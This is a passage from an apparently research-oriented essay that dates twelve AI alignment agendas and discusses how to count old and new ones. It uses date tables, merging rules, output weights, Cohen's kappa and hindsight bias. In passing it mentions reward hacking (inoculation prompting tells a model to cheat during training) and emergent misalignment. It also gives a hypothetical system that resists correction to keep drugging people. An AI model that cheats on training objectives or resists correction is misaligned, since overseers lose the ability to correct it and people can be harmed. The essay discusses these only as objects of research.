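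The forum post *Inoculation prompting* explains that the groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a shared name and release date. Both papers use the word "introduce" for the technique, and Anthropic credits Tan's group with the name. This is a clear case of multiple discovery, and it did not lead to an argument as activation steering did.

Neither paper was the first to state the idea. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a forum post that was online by 25 June 2025, already suggested asking an AI to cheat during training and then not asking it to afterwards. The post says it doesn't claim novelty for anything on the list. The closest precursor is probably conditional training, from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which tags good and bad text differently during training, then uses the good tag to generate output.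 Statisticians may recognise a much older practice, adding a nuisance variable to a regression so that the other variables don't get credit for its effect. The resemblance is loose, but it leaves open the possibility of a precursor from before 2019.

### Guaranteed safe AI and natural abstractions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gave a shared name to a family of approaches that aim for safety guarantees like those required of critical infrastructure. The family predates the name, since Gavin's 2023 review already listed two of its plans. Its precursor is the practice of proving that a program meets its specification, for which Tony Hoare published a set of logical rules in 1969. The evidence for a team is weaker, because Arb Research names several organisations in its 2025 entry, including the British funding agency ARIA and the Beneficial AI Foundation, but doesn't say when they took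 up the work.

Researchers who study natural abstractions ask whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, and how to translate between them when they do. If the theory worked, they might be able to find the part of an AI that acts as its goal and point it at what the AI's users value. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a related suggestion in his 1969 essay on natural kinds, that evolution had fitted people's sense of similarity to real divisions in the world.

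Arb Research's entry on natural abstractions names John Wentworth and several others and lists ten outputs, but gives no starting dates. It shows only that the agenda had statements, papers and people by November 2025. The true dates are probably earlier, and working back through Wentworth's posts could narrow them.

### Twelve agendas and their dates

Each cell gives the best date, followed by the range in brackets if there is one. A question mark means the range has no early limit.

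| Agenda | First precursor | First statement | First paper | First team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2008 (1960–2010) | 2010 (2010–2014) | Oct 2014 (2010–2015) | By Oct 2014 (2000–2014) |
| Learning from human feedback | 2008 (early 2000s–2011) | Dec 2014 (2008–2017) | June 2017 | By June 2017 (2015–2017) |
| Assistance games | 2007 (1998–2016) | June 2016 (?–2016) | June 2016 | Aug 2016 (?–2016) |
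| Debate | 1981 (1976–1997) | May 2018 (2016–2018) | May 2018 | By 2020 (2018–2020) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 1993 (?–2017) | Nov 2019 (2017–2021) | Mar 2020 (2017–2021) | By Mar 2020 (2018–2020) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2011 (2011–2016) | June 2020 (2016–2021) | Dec 2021 | Apr 2021 (Apr–Dec 2021) |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 1988 (?–2017) | Dec 2021 (2021–2023) | Dec 2023 | July 2023 (July–Dec 2023) |
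| Sparse autoencoders | 1996 (1996–2021) | Dec 2022 (Sept–Dec 2022) | Sept 2023 (Sept–Oct 2023) | By Dec 2022 (2021–2023) |
| Activation steering | 2015 (2013–2022) | Mar 2023 (Mar–May 2023) | June 2023 (June–Aug 2023) | By May 2023 (?–2023) |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 1969 (?–2023) | By 2023 (?–2023) | May 2024 (?–2024) | By Nov 2025 (?–2025) |
| Natural abstractions | 1969 (?–2025) | By Nov 2025 (?–2025) | By Nov 2025 (?–2025) | By Nov 2025 (?–2025) |
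| Inoculation prompting | Feb 2023 (?–2025) | By June 2025 (2023–2025) | Oct 2025 (2023–2025) | By Oct 2025 (Feb–Oct 2025) |

The next table uses the best dates, and treats "by 2020" as 2020. It shows how many of the twelve began before each cutoff.

| Rule | Before 1 Jan 2018 | Before 1 Jan 2019 | Before 1 Jan 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) |
| First statement | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) | 5 (42%) |
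| First paper | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) |
| First team | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) |

The choice of starting event matters far more than the cutoff. Moving the cutoff by a year reclassifies at most one agenda under any rule, while switching from the first precursor to the first statement reclassifies seven. Those seven are mechanistic interpretability, ELK, weak-to-strong generalisation, sparse autoencoders, activation steering, guaranteed safe AI and natural abstractions. In each case, somebody in another field or with another purpose had a version of the idea long before anyone proposed it for alignment.

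Debate is old by its first statement but new by its first team, because the clearest evidence of staff working on it comes from 2020. If the cutoff moves back to 2018, only debate changes, becoming new by its first statement as well, because Irving's paper came out in May of that year. If the cutoff moves forward to 2020, mechanistic interpretability becomes old, but only under the first-statement rule, because Hubinger's post appeared two months before that date. Corrigibility, learning from human feedback and assistance games are old under every rule, and inoculation prompting is always new.

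### Merging refinements

Sparse autoencoders score 6 against mechanistic interpretability on the scoring sheet for refinements, just low enough to merge the two. If researchers could fully reverse-engineer a network, they would no longer need a separate way to find its features. There is a stronger case for counting activation steering separately, because it could work even if nobody understood the network's algorithm. This one merger leaves eleven agendas.

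The sceptic of 2022 would merge more agendas, grouping ELK and weak-to-strong generalisation with debate under scalable oversight, and activation steering with the work on transparency. That would bring the count to eight.

| Rule, with a cutoff of 1 January 2019 | No merging | One merger | The sceptic's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
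| First statement | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| First paper | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| First team | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

When agendas are dated by first statement, the sceptic's grouping raises the old share from 4 of 12 to 4 of 8, because it reduces the number of new agendas from eight to four. When they are dated by first team, the share depends on whether scalable oversight includes amplification, which wasn't one of the twelve. If it does, Christiano's 2015 grant would make scalable oversight old by this rule too, and the share would be 4 of 8.

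Someone might also want to merge corrigibility with assistance games, since a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to accept correction. Soares and colleagues had already explained why that may not be enough. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy them, not about whether satisfaction is the right aim. Assistance games could therefore work as designed without solving corrigibility, which is a good reason to count the two separately. Both are old, so merging them would reduce the number of old agendas from four to three.

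### Counting with ranges

A count based on best dates doesn't show how much of the table is uncertain. A more cautious count uses each agenda's whole date range and treats the agenda as undecided if that range falls on both sides of the 2019 cutoff.

| Rule | Old | Undecided | New | Possible old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 7 | 5 | 0 | 58–100% |
| First statement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33–67% |
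| First paper | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33–58% |
| First team | 3 | 5 | 4 | 25–67% |

Dating agendas by their first paper gives the narrowest range, as expected, since that event has the best records. No agenda can safely be counted as new if it is dated by its precursor, because a longer search could always find an older one.

Best dates also tend to make agendas look new. For example, the earlier count treated "by November 2025" as the start date of a team for guaranteed safe AI, when it is only the latest date the team could have started.

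### Weighting by papers or people

So far each agenda has counted equally, which suits a question about the variety of ideas. Someone who wants to know what most alignment papers are about should give larger agendas more weight.

Arb Research lists 44 outputs on sparse coding for the year to November 2025, 33 on reverse engineering, 15 on activation engineering, six on debate and four on inoculation prompting. Matching all twelve agendas to its entries gives 170 outputs. The match is rough, because learning from human feedback has no entry and is counted using the 16 outputs listed for alignment after pretraining. Corrigibility has two entries, with 19 outputs between them. If agendas are dated by when they were first stated, the four old ones account for 46 of the 170 outputs, or 27 per cent, which is only two more than sparse coding alone.

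Weighting each agenda by its number of researchers could give a very different answer. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, the broad category that includes learning from human feedback. If that agenda had 500 researchers and each of the other eleven had 20, the four old agendas would have 560 of the 720 researchers.

| Weighting | First statement before 2019 | First statement before 2020 |
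|---|---|---|
| Each agenda equally | 33% | 42% |
| By outputs in 2025 | 27% | 46% |
| By researchers, with the imagined staff numbers | 78% | 81% |

A weighted count can also be more sensitive to one doubtful date. Moving mechanistic interpretability to the other side of the cutoff raises the share by 8 percentage points when agendas count equally and by 19 when they are weighted by outputs. A funder who wants to know whether more researchers lead to more new agendas should count agendas equally, because the weights in the other two rows mostly reflect how popular an agenda became after it started.

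### What a proper count would need

These twelve agendas illustrate the method but cannot be used to estimate the age of the field. Several were included because people had argued about their origins, so they are more likely than most to have a known precursor. Even a random sample of twelve would give an imprecise estimate. If four of them were old, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of old agendas in a large field would run from about 10 to 65 per cent.

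A better count would include every agenda on a named list, or a random sample from it. Arb Research's 2025 review lists roughly 70 agendas, few enough to date them all. One person spending a day on each would need about 14 working weeks. The count should use a single edition of the review, because the categories change every year.

Each event needs a range of years, especially the formation of the first team. Timelines Wiki lists Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, as apparently starting in 2019 but only taking off in 2021. Choosing a single year would mean deciding whether an organisation begins when its founders start work or when it has enough staff to matter.

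Two people should also date the agendas without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they classify 70 agendas as old or new and agree on 56. The first marks 40 as old and the second marks 38.

| | Second coder: old | Second coder: new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: old | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| First coder: new | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 38 | 32 | 70 |

They agree 80 per cent of the time, but two people guessing would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

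*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders assigned their labels at random but kept the same totals, they would agree with probability

*p*ₑ = (40/70 × 38/70) + (30/70 × 32/70) ≈ 0.51.

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.60. The coders achieved roughly 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond what chance would produce.

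Their totals are closer than this, at 57 and 54 per cent old, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Both coders called 32 agendas old, and 46 were called old by at least one coder. A cautious report would therefore give the old share as 46 to 66 per cent until they had discussed the 14 on which they disagreed.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every agenda gets the same label, as happens with precursors. If each coder marked 65 of the 70 agendas as old and their labels matched on 62 of the 70, their raw agreement would rise to 89 per cent. But chance agreement would be 87 per cent, and kappa would fall to about 0.14. The coders would be agreeing mostly because they had marked almost every agenda as old, and would have shown little ability to identify the few exceptions.

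Two coders can agree closely and still make the same mistakes because they lack the same knowledge, so it would help if one of them came from another part of machine learning.

### Dead agendas and very young ones

Current lists leave out much of what people have tried, because an agenda drops off when work on it stops. Suppose 40 agendas began before 2019 and 40 began later. If half the old ones and a tenth of the new ones have since stopped, a current list has 20 old and 36 new agendas, so about 36 per cent of the list is old, compared with half of all the agendas tried.

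That figure correctly measures how much of today's work is old. It would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the field has become more inventive, because the number of new agendas was the same in both periods. A count meant to measure inventiveness should combine lists from several years and include agendas that are no longer active.

Very young agendas are missing for a different reason. People take time to recognise them. The ELK report of December 2021 first stated weak-to-strong generalisation as one proposal among many, and the idea did not have a full paper until the end of 2023. Anyone counting agendas in September 2022 would have missed it. If every agenda took two years to recognise, a field producing them at a steady rate would always seem to have stopped two years ago. This delay may have contributed to the sceptic's impression in 2022.

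Recognition can be much faster. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) has a separate entry for inoculation prompting, an agenda whose first papers had come out that October. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, went from a first paper in February 2025 to 17 listed outputs by November. Because these delays vary so much, it is safest to leave the last two years out of any comparison of pace, or to compare lists made equally long after the periods they cover.

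### Finding precursors in hindsight

People look hardest for the origins of ideas that succeeded. Once an agenda has dozens of papers, its critics search for earlier versions, its supporters write histories, and reviewers ask for missing references. Abandoned ideas get none of this scrutiny, so they can look original because nobody has checked. Knowing how an agenda turned out also makes an old text look more like a forerunner than it would have at the time.

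The twelve agendas don't show a clear pattern of this kind. Sparse autoencoders have the most outputs and a precursor from 1996, but weak-to-strong generalisation has only four outputs and a precursor from 1988. Even so, age may explain why inoculation prompting is the only agenda without an old precursor, since historians have had little more than a year to look for one. If they accepted the statisticians' nuisance variables as a precursor, all twelve agendas would be old under the precursor rule, and the rule could no longer distinguish between them.

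Searchers can reduce this bias by spending the same number of hours on every agenda, whether it is famous, obscure or abandoned. They should work from the one-sentence description of the central idea and, as far as possible, not know how the agenda turned out. That is hardly practical for well-known agendas, so it helps to record how long each precursor took to find. If older precursors of the famous agendas turned up only after extra searching, the difference from other agendas would be due more to the search than to the ideas.
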